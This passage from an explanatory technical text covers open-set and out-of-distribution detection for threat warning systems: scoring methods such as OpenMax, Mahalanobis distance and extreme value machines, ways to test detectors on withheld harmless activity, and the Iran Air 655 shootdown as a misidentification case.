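The constant λ sets how much the training errors count. The paper's own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second, parallel boundary to a classifier that has one flat boundary, so the class fills the slab between the two instead of everything on one side. For the altitude classifier, this would mean adding an upper limit to the hostile range.

This definition has a drawback in threat detection. If open space begins three spreads from the nearest mean, the distance rule has zero open-space risk by construction, whether the missiles' spread is 80 or 150 km. But with the 150 km spread, it labels the research rocket hostile. Minimising open-space risk protects against errors on objects far from everything known, but not on harmless objects that resemble missiles, because those are not in open space.

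Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much of a task consists of unknown classes, which they call openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. An openness of zero means that there are no unknown classes. Geng and colleagues found that the formula can give impossible results. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, it gives about −0.05. They replaced the target classes in the denominator with the training classes:

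openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + training classes))

The same case then has an openness of 0.11. A detector trained on two classes and tested on those two plus three new ones has an openness of 0.24. The figure depends only on the number of classes, so three new kinds of weather balloon would give a missile-warning task a higher openness than one new rocket that flies like a Trident, although the rocket is the harder problem.

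### Using the classifier's own scores

Most methods follow the same rule, which *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) applies to epileptic seizures in brain recordings. The system computes a familiarity score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ:

- If s(x) ≥ τ, answer with the best-fitting known class.
- If s(x) < τ, answer "unknown".

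Engineers usually set τ from known data alone, for example so that 95 percent of known inputs pass. Methods differ mainly in how they compute s(x).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its best answer. It requires only a trained classifier, and it assumes that unknown inputs get lower confidence than known ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they often do. Even when a digit classifier gives noise 91 percent confidence, it tends to give correctly recognised digits more, so the ranking is useful although the percentage is misleading. In the altitude example, the ranking is also wrong. The research rocket gets 99.9 percent and an average missile gets 98.9 percent, so any threshold that rejects the rocket also rejects the missile.

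OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2016) introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaces softmax with a calculation that includes an unknown class. It uses the network's whole list of class scores, because related classes tend to respond together. A picture of a hammerhead shark, for instance, also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales. The method has two stages, the first of which takes place once, after training:

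1. For each class, average the score lists of all training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances.

The second stage takes place for every new input:

1. Measure how far its score list lies from the averages of the few highest-scoring classes.
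2. Use the fitted curves to estimate how extreme each distance is, and reduce that class's score accordingly.
3. Add up everything removed and make it the score of the unknown class.
4. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

Suppose a network gives "hostile" a score of 8 and "harmless" a score of 2. Softmax converts these scores into a 99.8 percent probability of "hostile". If the pattern of scores is so odd that OpenMax keeps only 30 percent of each, they fall to 2.4 and 0.6. The 7 points removed go to the unknown class, which then gets about 99 percent of the probability.

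OpenMax needs the original training examples, plus a sample of unknown ones to tune its settings. It assumes that one average pattern describes a class well and that unknown inputs produce a different pattern. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that the method can fail when an unknown class is closely related to a known one, such as another type of shark. A research rocket that resembles a Trident missile poses the same problem.

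### Measuring distance from known examples

Other methods measure how far an input is from the training data. They usually do this with the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance extends the idea of counting spreads to many features at once:

d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here φ(x) is the feature list of the input, μ_c is the average feature list for class *c*, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, *d* is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the class average. The system rejects an input if even the nearest class average is too far away.

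The method needs enough examples to estimate the averages and Σ. In its usual form, it also assumes that every class follows a bell-shaped distribution with the same Σ. Using the same Σ matters even in the altitude example. If engineers pooled equal numbers of missiles with a spread of 80 km and research rockets with a spread of 100 km, the shared spread would be about 91 km. The new rocket would then be 2.8 spreads from the missile average, so the detector would label it hostile.

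*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that both assumptions fail badly for some modern image networks. The overall size of the feature list varied much more than a bell-shaped distribution allows, and inputs with small features looked familiar whatever they showed, so plain black images could pass. The paper's remedy, scaling every feature list to the same overall size before measuring, improved results consistently across 44 networks.

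A detector can also measure the spread of each class separately. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) identify drones by their radio signals. For each known type, their system measures how far the training signals lie from their average, and it rejects a new signal that lies more than three standard deviations beyond the typical distance. They trained it on 18 types of drone and kept six others as unknowns.

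Nearest-neighbour methods avoid assumptions about the shape of a class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) stored the scaled features of all training examples and measured the distance from a new input to its *k*-th closest example. They used a *k* of 50 for a dataset with ten image classes and 200 for one with a hundred. The method needs access to the training data, though modern search software can search billions of examples in milliseconds. The method still assumes that unknown inputs lie far from known ones. If enough past missiles had reached heights near 1,450 km, the new rocket would have close neighbours and the detector would classify it as a missile.

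The extreme value machine, from Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, sets the limits of a class by looking at its rivals. For each training example, it finds the closest examples of other classes, takes half the distance to each and fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances. The probability that a new input at distance *d* belongs with that example is:

Ψ = exp(−(d / λ)^κ)

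The fit supplies λ and κ. The system picks the class with the highest such probability, or answers "unknown" if that probability is below a threshold. Rudd and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by leaving some known classes out of training and treating them as unknown. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) describes the formula for setting the threshold as a heuristic.

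This method assumes that a class extends about halfway to its nearest known rival. That is risky when the list of harmless classes has gaps, because the model treats a wider range of activity as hostile when designers have recorded little harmless activity near the missiles. Suppose the highest familiar research rockets reached 600 km and a known missile reached 1,200 km. Half the distance between them is 300 km, so the model would treat heights up to about 1,500 km as probably hostile, including the new rocket's.

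### One-class models and an "other" class

A one-class model learns from a single group and rejects whatever lies outside it. Geng and colleagues describe two standard forms. Support vector data description encloses the training data in the smallest possible sphere, while a one-class support vector machine separates the data from the origin of the feature space by the widest possible margin. Both assume that the training group is compact and reasonably complete. Salehi and colleagues note that one neural-network version, after long training, maps every input to the same point, so nothing looks abnormal.

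These models need no examples of the unknown, and they often include anomaly detectors trained only on normal activity. But merging known classes into one discards the differences between them. A model trained on all past flights, hostile and harmless, can flag a flight as unfamiliar, but it cannot tell a familiar missile from a familiar research rocket. A model trained only on harmless flights would reject both the missile and an unfamiliar research rocket.

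The most direct approach is to add an "other" class. Engineers collect examples outside the classes of interest and train the classifier to recognise them. This works for known unknowns, such as radar clutter, but as Bendale and Boult point out, nobody can train on every possible unknown object. The method assumes that future unknowns will resemble the collected ones. Some developers generate artificial examples instead, but *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) notes that these images are often unrealistic and work less well on complex data.

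Hein and colleagues used noise for a similar purpose, training networks to spread their probability evenly over all classes when the input was a noise image. They also searched around each noise image for a variant that raised the network's confidence, and trained on that too. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated real images. But a new research rocket looks much more like a missile than like noise, so this training might do little to lower a detector's confidence that the rocket is a missile.

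### Unknowns that resemble a known class

The hardest unknowns are close to a known class, and better features do not necessarily help with them. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested a classifier on aircraft variants it had never seen. Of those it classified with at least 90 percent confidence, it accepted 48 percent as known types when using an older network's features and 87 percent when using a stronger network's. Large models trained on both images and text can recognise many more concepts, but Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 of them and found that newer ones were not always better at recognising unusual concepts.

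Chen and colleagues propose a method called EGUR-A, which checks whether the class that the classifier suggests has enough evidence to accept the input. It applies four tests:

- Is the input close enough to that class's own training examples?
- Is it clearly closer to them than to those of any other class?
- Do most of its nearest neighbours belong to the class?
- Is the class's average clearly nearer than the next one?

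The method uses the lowest of the four results, so a strong result on one test cannot make up for failing another. It combines that result with a measure of how much of the input's feature list falls outside the main patterns of the known data. It chooses the weights and threshold using only known examples. On three image collections, it accepted fewer confident unknowns than competing methods but rejected between 24 and 70 percent of the known images.

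EGUR-A also divides rejected inputs into those that resemble a known class but lack enough support and those that resemble nothing known. This distinction could help staff in a warning centre decide what to check. They could check launch notices for large rockets if a signal resembled a Trident but wasn't close enough to past Tridents, or check the radar for a fault if it resembled nothing on record.

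All of these methods depend on what the sensors measure. If a harmless rocket matches a missile in every measured feature, it will pass every distance or support test as a missile, and only another kind of information can distinguish the two.

### "Unknown" does not mean harmless

A detector answers "unknown" when an input doesn't fit the training data. How much danger this implies depends on which classes the designers included. In the seizure benchmark, the unknown classes are rarer kinds of seizure, so an unknown recording still shows a patient having a seizure. In the drone system, an unknown signal comes from an unfamiliar model of drone, which might belong to an attacker or a hobbyist.

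Security researchers often take "unknown" to mean a new attack. Jia (2020), in *Deep Learning and Open Set Malware Classification*, defines the unknown class as malicious software absent from the training data. Hassen and Chan tested their method on two collections of malware by treating some families as unknown. The collections contained no harmless programs, so every unknown input was malicious. This definition makes sense for sorting files already identified as malware. If a company applied it to all the software on its computers, the detector could label a new backup program as a new kind of attack.

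The opposite mistake is to treat "unknown" as an all-clear. Like any other observation, the answer has a likelihood ratio. The invented warning system described earlier follows a million familiar harmless tracks and 5,000 new ones a year, with one attack a century. Suppose it answers "unknown" for 0.3 percent of the familiar tracks and 90 percent of the new ones, which makes 7,500 harmless unknowns a year. If the next attack used a completely new weapon that the system always labeled "unknown", the likelihood ratio would be about 134, so the answer would be evidence of an attack. But attacks are so rare that only about one unknown in 750,000 would be hostile. If the attack used a familiar missile that the system labeled "unknown" 5 percent of the time, the ratio would be only about 7.

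An unknown track therefore deserves more attention than an ordinary one, but it is not enough reason to respond as if under attack. Staff should judge its danger separately, using signs such as where it is heading and whether anything else is happening.

### What to do with an unknown

Answering "unknown" postpones a decision, so the detector's operators need a plan for what to do next. One choice is to hold the case, which means raising no alarm yet and continuing to watch. This suits cases that will become clearer on their own, as the Norwegian rocket's path did. The hold needs a time limit and a default action for when it expires, since otherwise it has the same effect as answering "harmless". An apparent submarine attack on the United States leaves hardly any time for a hold.

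A detector that answers "unknown" can also seek more data. Bendale and Boult suggest using a different kind of sensor, or cleaning up the input and trying again. In one of their examples, OpenMax rejected a subtly altered picture of a hammerhead shark but recognised it after slight blurring. Retrying is risky because each attempt is another chance for the system to choose a wrong class. For an unfamiliar rocket, a predicted landing point or a matching launch notice is more useful than measuring its altitude again.

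The system can also refer the case to a person, who needs to see which known examples came closest and which tests the input failed. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) estimates how reliable a finished system's decisions are without changing the system. Those estimates could help choose which cases to refer. A reviewer's answer can later become a new label for training. The drone system of Liu and colleagues automates part of this by storing rejected signals and grouping similar ones into possible new types.

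Referral works only if there are few enough cases for people to handle. If engineers set the threshold so that 95 percent of known inputs pass, as researchers commonly do, the hypothetical warning system would reject 50,000 familiar tracks a year, or 137 a day, on top of any new ones. If it rejected only 0.3 percent of familiar tracks, that would be about eight a day, similar to the number of routine display conferences NORAD held in the early 1980s. But loosening the threshold that far would also let more unknowns pass as known.

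While a case is unresolved, the system can take a reversible precaution. Müller and Hein mention moving to a safe state. One example is passing a doubtful biology question to a weaker AI model. In missile warning, commanders could send crews to their aircraft without letting them take off, but an opponent may see even that as a threat.

An attacker who learns how the detector treats unknowns can exploit the rule. If "unknown" always leads to a delay, an attack that looks unfamiliar gains time, and the attacker could send many odd but harmless objects to keep reviewers busy while the real attack arrives. Operators can limit both problems by reviewing the unknowns that could do the most harm first and shortening the hold for them.

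## Testing a detector on harmless activity it has never seen

Engineers usually test a classifier on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. Every kind of activity then appears in both the training data and the test data, so the test measures how well the detector handles familiar activity. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), four intrusion detectors caught at least 99.9 percent of familiar attacks, with false alarms on about 1 percent of harmless traffic. The paper calls these figures a ceiling, not an estimate of performance in the field. To estimate how a detector will handle new harmless activity, engineers have to test it on a whole kind of harmless activity that they kept out of training.

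### Withholding a harmless class

Security researchers more often withhold attacks than harmless activity from the training data. Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017) ran an early open-set experiment in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*. They used KDDCUP'99, an old public collection of network connections whose test data include types of attack missing from the training data. They compared an ordinary classifier with one whose class probabilities fall to zero far from the training examples. The ordinary classifier was right on 91.1 percent of connections and the other on 90.1 percent. When the classifiers could also answer "unknown", both were right on 91.5 percent.

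The gain was small partly because more than 95 percent of the test connections belonged to known classes. Once accuracy on unknown connections counted for 7 percent of the total score, the open-set classifier was clearly better. Cruz and colleagues presented the experiment as a check of the theory because the data did not resemble traffic on a modern network. All the unknown classes were attacks, and new forms of normal traffic still counted as "normal", so the experiment could not measure how often new harmless traffic would cause a false alarm. Cruz and colleagues noted that a working system might need to treat such traffic differently.

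Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, withheld 3,634 harmless programs from training, out of a dataset of 184,103 malicious and harmless Windows programs. Canale chose them because they came from a different toolchain, the set of tools that turns source code into a finished program. A neural network that read the programs' raw bytes detected 99.9 percent of malware with false alarms on 0.1 percent of familiar harmless programs. But no threshold that kept false alarms on the withheld programs to 1 percent or less detected any malware.

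At a looser threshold, the network sent 0.09 percent of familiar harmless programs for further inspection, but 29.9 percent of the withheld ones. It had apparently learned to recognise toolchains as well as malware. A version that read whole files, rather than only the first two megabytes, did no better. A second model, which used structural features of the files, still detected 99.2 percent of malware. This is good evidence for using structural features with this toolchain, but the test withheld only one class. On Apple computers, the performance of a model that relied on file headers fell almost to chance when the malware changed format.

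### A test procedure

A test for benign novelty can follow these steps:

1. Group the harmless data by kind and origin, such as the toolchain, launch site or recording session. Reserve the most recent months.
2. Withhold one whole kind, along with everything else from the same origin, and train on the rest.
3. Choose a threshold that detects a fixed share of attacks, such as 95 percent, using attacks that were not in the training data.
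4. Without changing the threshold, run the detector on the withheld kind. Record how often it raises an alarm and how often it answers "unknown".
5. Return that kind to the training data, withhold another and repeat.
6. Run the final detector on the reserved months, and report the false-alarm rate for each kind separately.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether related traffic is kept together when the data is split into training and test sets. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a model to recognise types of encrypted network traffic. On one dataset it scored 0.992 out of 1 with a random split, but 0.567 when all traffic from a recording had to stay in the same set. Each recording contained a single application, so with a random split a model could do well by recognising the recording. A simple classifier given only the recording's identification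 number scored 0.983 with that split. Part of the drop had another cause: some applications had only one or two recordings, so keeping recordings whole could leave those applications out of training altogether.

On a second dataset, a month of traffic from a national research network, splitting the data by day or by user made no difference, but splitting it by server lowered the score from 0.780 to 0.588. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend a quick check, before training, of how well each identifier predicts the answer by itself, and a split under which none of them does.

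Testing a detector on data newer than its training data includes changes that nobody thought to withhold. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of data and set its threshold to give false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless files. Over the next 11 months, the false-alarm rate reached 0.35 percent in one month and 0.62 percent in another. *VOLTRON* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.72 percent in a test on new malware families and 20 percent in one on newer apps. A time split can test only changes that have already happened, so it works best alongside a test on withheld classes.

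### Choosing what to withhold

The withheld classes should include some activities that closely resemble attacks and some unlike anything in the training data. The look-alikes are usually harder to recognise as new, as *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* shows for internet traffic. When this 2026 study withheld one service at a time, classifiers confidently assigned its traffic to a similar known service. For example, they labelled most video on the FreeNet network as web browsing.

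Canale also built a simulated company network with harmless activities that resemble attacks, including emergency repairs, software launches and nightly backups. In one two-day test, these activities caused about half of the false alarms. One version of a rule meant to catch the theft of large amounts of data ignored the time of day and raised ten false alarms, all on backup traffic. Another version compared each transfer with earlier ones at the same hour. It raised no false alarms and detected more attacks.

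Testers should also try a trivial detector that flags everything new. *GRASP* (2026) did this on several collections of computer activity by flagging every program absent from the training data. In one collection, 69 of 150 flagged programs belonged to attacks. In another, only 2 of 273 did, and in a third, none of 1,557. If the attacks in a test introduce new programs and little else is new, a detector can score well just by flagging anything new.

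### AUROC and false alarms at 95 percent detection

The usual summary measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods. But it does not give the number of alarms at a particular threshold, which the staff who answer them need to know.

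To find the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection, or FPR@95, the tester sets the threshold so that 95 percent of attacks raise an alarm, then measures the share of harmless inputs that also raise one. In research on unknown inputs, FPR@95 instead means the share of unknown inputs that a system accepts as known when its threshold accepts 95 percent of the known ones. Accepting an unknown input causes a false alarm only if the input is harmless and the system then labels it hostile.

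A good average can hide one disastrous class. In this invented test of a missile-warning system, large research rockets are the withheld class:

| Harmless class | Share of harmless test data | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 60% | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| Small research rockets | 39% | 0.998 | 0.3% |
| Large research rockets | 1% | 0.20 | 97% |
| All together | 100% | 0.991 | 1.1% |

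The combined figures are averages weighted by each class's share of the data, so a rare class hardly affects them, even though almost every large rocket would cause a false alarm. Sensor researchers have found a similar problem in real data. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) tested an electronic nose that identifies plant diseases by smell, and reported results for each withheld disease separately. For two of them, the softmax score did worse than chance because the network was more confident about the unknown samples than about the known ones. A distance score stayed above 0.93 for every disease.

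Even the AUROC for a single class can mislead. In the toolchain test, Canale's raw-byte network had an AUROC of 0.958 on the withheld programs because most of them scored lower than most malware. But 18 percent of them scored above 0.999 out of 1, which made it impossible to find a useful threshold.

A low false-alarm rate also means little unless the detector catches attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a model on traffic from Monday to Thursday and tested it on Friday's. The model raised false alarms on only 0.03 percent of harmless connections, but it detected none of the 329 connections from hijacked computers and only 0.1 percent of 18,480 port scans, in which an attacker looks for ways into a network. It labelled almost everything unfamiliar as harmless. Setting a required detection rate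 first would have exposed this failure, because the threshold would have had to fall until the model caught enough attacks.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials. If its true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

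| Trials without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The single announced rocket launch of January 1999, which caused no alarm, therefore provides almost no evidence about the false alarm rate. Likewise, ten years without a false alarm are still compatible with a rate of about one every three years.

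Showing that errors are very rare takes an enormous sample. The hypothetical warning system described earlier had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each familiar track. To support that figure, testers would need to run the system on 3 million tracks, or three years of its traffic, without a false alarm. A detector with exactly that error rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, so it would need a much lower rate to pass reliably.

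An upper bound on the false alarm rate applies only to activity like that in the test. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms when its scanner checked 270 harmless add-ons for AI agents, and gives an upper bound of 1.4 percent, using a slightly more cautious formula. But the researchers generated these add-ons to contain nothing malicious, and they acknowledge that real ones, which routinely run other programs and connect to the network, would be a harder test.

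The trials must also be independent. If all 3,634 programs in Canale's withheld class had passed, the bound would have been about 0.08 percent for programs from that toolchain, but the test would still have been a single trial for new toolchains in general. If a detector passes on 20 withheld kinds of activity, it could still fail on up to 14 percent of new kinds, and lowering that bound to 5 percent requires passing on 59 kinds. These figures assume that future kinds resemble the withheld ones, which is doubtful because testers can withhold only activity they already know about.

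### Why current methods miss unknown inputs

Better tests can reveal these errors, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most current methods cannot remove them. A classifier learns the features that separate its known classes, and these may not be the features that distinguish an unknown class.

An image network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95 percent of new test images correctly. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so when it was shown dogs, it gave them almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks.

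The confidence scores of larger networks did badly too. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of images from outside the 1,000 categories the networks were meant to recognise. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known images, softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5 percent of unknown ones. The rate ranged from 45 percent for the largest network on nature photographs to 83 percent for a small network on a collection chosen to resemble the known images. Three related scores also accepted more than 60 percent of unknown images on average.

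Familiar inputs can also produce low confidence. For example, photographs that show several known objects often do, and the scores separated these photographs poorly from unknown images, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Li and colleagues also tested the main remedies:

- **An "other" class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since these resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines and keyboards.
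- **Outlier exposure.** This trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. It improved the detection of most unknown classes, but accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on known objects in changed conditions, such as fog, blur or a different style of photograph.
- **Larger models.** For each model, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, an advantage that no real detector would have. Even with the largest model, its AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on the hardest collection.

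They call this last shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their classifier could draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better. Still, a detector that has never seen the unknown images has a much harder task.

Models that estimate how common an input is do not solve the problem either. Suppose a training set has as many cats as dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. Each dog breed is about 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds would rate every dog as unusual, even though dogs are familiar. To decide whether an input is new, a detector needs a likelihood ratio, which compares the input's probability among new things with its probability among familiar ones. The training data supply only the probability among familiar things.

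The percentages come mostly from images and may not apply to radar or computer networks, but the cause is general. A detector trained to separate missiles from small rockets may never learn what separates missiles from large rockets. Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in network traffic when they withheld three harmless applications from training. Distance scores had an AUROC of about 0.93 but still accepted about a third of the unknown traffic as known, compared with 56 percent for softmax confidence.

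In the same experiment, training meant to push the known classes further apart made the model worse at detecting unknown ones. Removing that training cut the share of unknown inputs the model accepted from 34 to 25 percent. Sharma and colleagues suggest that widely spread classes leave less empty space for an unknown input to fall into. They compared only five versions of the model, so this explanation is tentative.

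### When a detector can learn to recognise the unknown

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study whether any method can succeed at OOD detection. In their mathematical model, a learner receives examples only from a known source and must then decide whether each new input came from that source or an unseen one. If the two sources overlap, some errors are unavoidable. They prove that the learner can fail even without overlap, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many possible sources, which can differ on every input the learner has not seen.

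A learner can tell known inputs from unknown ones if every unknown input lies more than a distance τ from anything the known source can produce. It accepts whatever falls within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It will never accept an unknown input, and it will wrongly reject fewer known ones as examples accumulate. Without a minimum distance, the learner can still tell them apart if the two sources do not overlap and one of them has a smooth distribution, which thins out gradually towards its edge so that few of its inputs lie close to the boundary.

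Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish uniform learning, where one fixed number of examples is enough for every possible source, from the weaker non-uniform learning, where the learner eventually succeeds but the number of examples it needs depends on the source. A minimum distance or a smooth distribution is enough for non-uniform learning. Either condition also gives uniform learning if the known inputs occupy a region of limited size.

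The peak heights of rockets can illustrate the uniform case. Suppose all familiar flights fall within a range of 1,500 km, and any unknown flight differs from every possible familiar one by more than 50 km. Divide the range into 30 bands of 50 km, and accept a new flight if an earlier one reached its band. The average share of familiar flights that this rule wrongly rejects has a limit:

share wrongly rejected ≤ number of bands / (2.718 × number of past flights)

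About 1,100 past flights are enough to bring this below 1 percent. If engineers also divided speed into 30 bands, there would be 900 combinations, and they would need about 33,000 flights.

Threat detection often doesn't meet the main condition, because nothing keeps a harmless rocket at least 50 km from the heights that missiles reach. Tests on past flights can't prove that future flights will stay that far from those heights.

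A detector can recognise that an input is new without identifying what kind of new thing it is. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) found that common scores separated unknown images from known ones well but gave similar values to very different kinds of unknown image. The paper also proves that, for almost any single score, different sources can produce exactly the same distribution of values. An unfamiliar research rocket and an unfamiliar weapon could therefore get the same score. The paper's method, DISC, takes several measurements of each input and could also classify the kind of novelty.

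### Broad training and expected novelties

These negative results don't rule out useful detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data often have favourable properties, such as a gap between known and unknown inputs. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, since a network that has learned more features is more likely to have one that distinguishes a new class. Among 54 image models, those more accurate on known classes were usually better at detecting unknown ones.

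Some of this improvement may come from a flaw in the test. Detection improved sharply in models whose pretraining included the larger image collection from which the "unknown" images came, so the models may have already seen the classes the test was meant to withhold. The same problem can affect tests of misuse filters built on large language models, because developers may not know whether the training text covered a supposedly new kind of request.

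Detectors also do better when engineers can predict what kind of unfamiliar activity they will encounter. Li and colleagues found that choosing the best features for one collection of unknown images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, though those features could make detection worse on another collection. A missile-warning team that expects larger research rockets could therefore train its detector on several types of simulated flights and withhold one type to test whether the training carries over to it. The team would need separate tests for other kinds of novelty, such as an echo from the Moon.

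## Identifying unfamiliar aircraft, balloons and drones

Air-defence crews often meet benign novelty as something quite ordinary, such as a late airliner, a flock of birds or a party balloon. They have to identify it while it is still in the air, and they normally have five checks:

1. They follow the object on radar, which gives its position, course and speed, and sometimes its height. Radar may not tell them what the object is, because a small drone and a bird can return similar echoes.
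2. They query its transponder, a radio that replies with a code. Birds, balloons and many small drones have no transponder, and a hostile pilot can switch one off or send a civil code.
3. They compare its path with flight plans and air corridors, the routes that airliners follow. But flights run late, many light aircraft file no plan, and an attacker can fly along a corridor.
4. They call it by radio. The pilot may be listening to another frequency, or may not realise which aircraft the caller means.
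5. They look at it with a camera or from a fighter. This gives the best evidence, but it takes time and depends on light and weather.

The transponder, flight plan and radio checks work fairly well for airliners, which normally cooperate with all three. They are nearly useless for small objects, because a bird and a hostile drone will both fail them. The likelihood ratio of failing is therefore close to 1, which means that a failure barely changes the odds that the object is hostile.

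### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) compares the crew's memories with the ship's recorded data, so readers can follow how each check failed.

The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and the crew had intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats.

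The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, heading towards the ship. The radar operators could not tell how large it was, and the crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

Flight 655 sent a civil transponder code from takeoff until the missiles hit. But the sailor in charge of identification also saw a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The range setting on his equipment did not move with the aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds the equipment kept querying transponders near the airport. The military code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since radio signals were travelling unusually far over the sea that day. The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew kept treating the airliner as one, although the ship's main computer never recorded a military code for it.

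The airliner was on the published schedule but took off 27 minutes late. A sailor checked the schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*. The airliner was also inside its 20-mile-wide corridor, about 3.4 miles from the centre. But the air-warfare officer's screen showed the corridor as a single line, and Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, believed that airliners nearly always kept to the middle.

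Nobody on the airliner answered the radio. UPI (1988) reported that the International Civil Aviation Organization found seven of the warnings were on a military frequency the airliner could not receive and four were on the civil emergency frequency. The pilots were supposed to monitor the civil frequency, but the American investigators thought they were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control. The warnings also identified the aircraft by its course, speed or position instead of its transponder code, so a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft they were for. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight near Dubai had followed another American warship's instruction to turn and almost collided with a civilian aircraft.

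No American fighter was close enough to look at the airliner. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

In the last minute, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recorded data show it climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. The ship's large screens could not display altitude, so officers had to read it from small consoles or rely on what others told them. The investigators suggested that a petty officer may have called out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others took it for altitude, or that he misread his console. Several sailors later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Navy medical experts suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of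 what is happening unconsciously distort information to fit their belief.

The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had much of the same information. Two of its sailors recalled identifying the aircraft as a civil flight, and its captain judged that it was no threat. This is good evidence that the data allowed a better judgment, though the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. An officer on the Vincennes also called out that the contact might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

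Past experience may have misled the crew about base rates. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But these contacts had already attracted suspicion. Civil flights were common among all departures from Bandar Abbas. The Navy had challenged seven F-14s since mid-June, while the airport's schedule listed seven civil flight numbers for 3 July alone.

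Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that calling the aircraft an F-14 was not a critical mistake, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way. He also thought that a civil code and a place in the corridor proved little, since an attacker could copy both. He was right about each sign separately. But if unknown aircraft are assumed hostile and every harmless sign might be a disguise, an airliner can hardly clear itself except by answering the radio or turning away.

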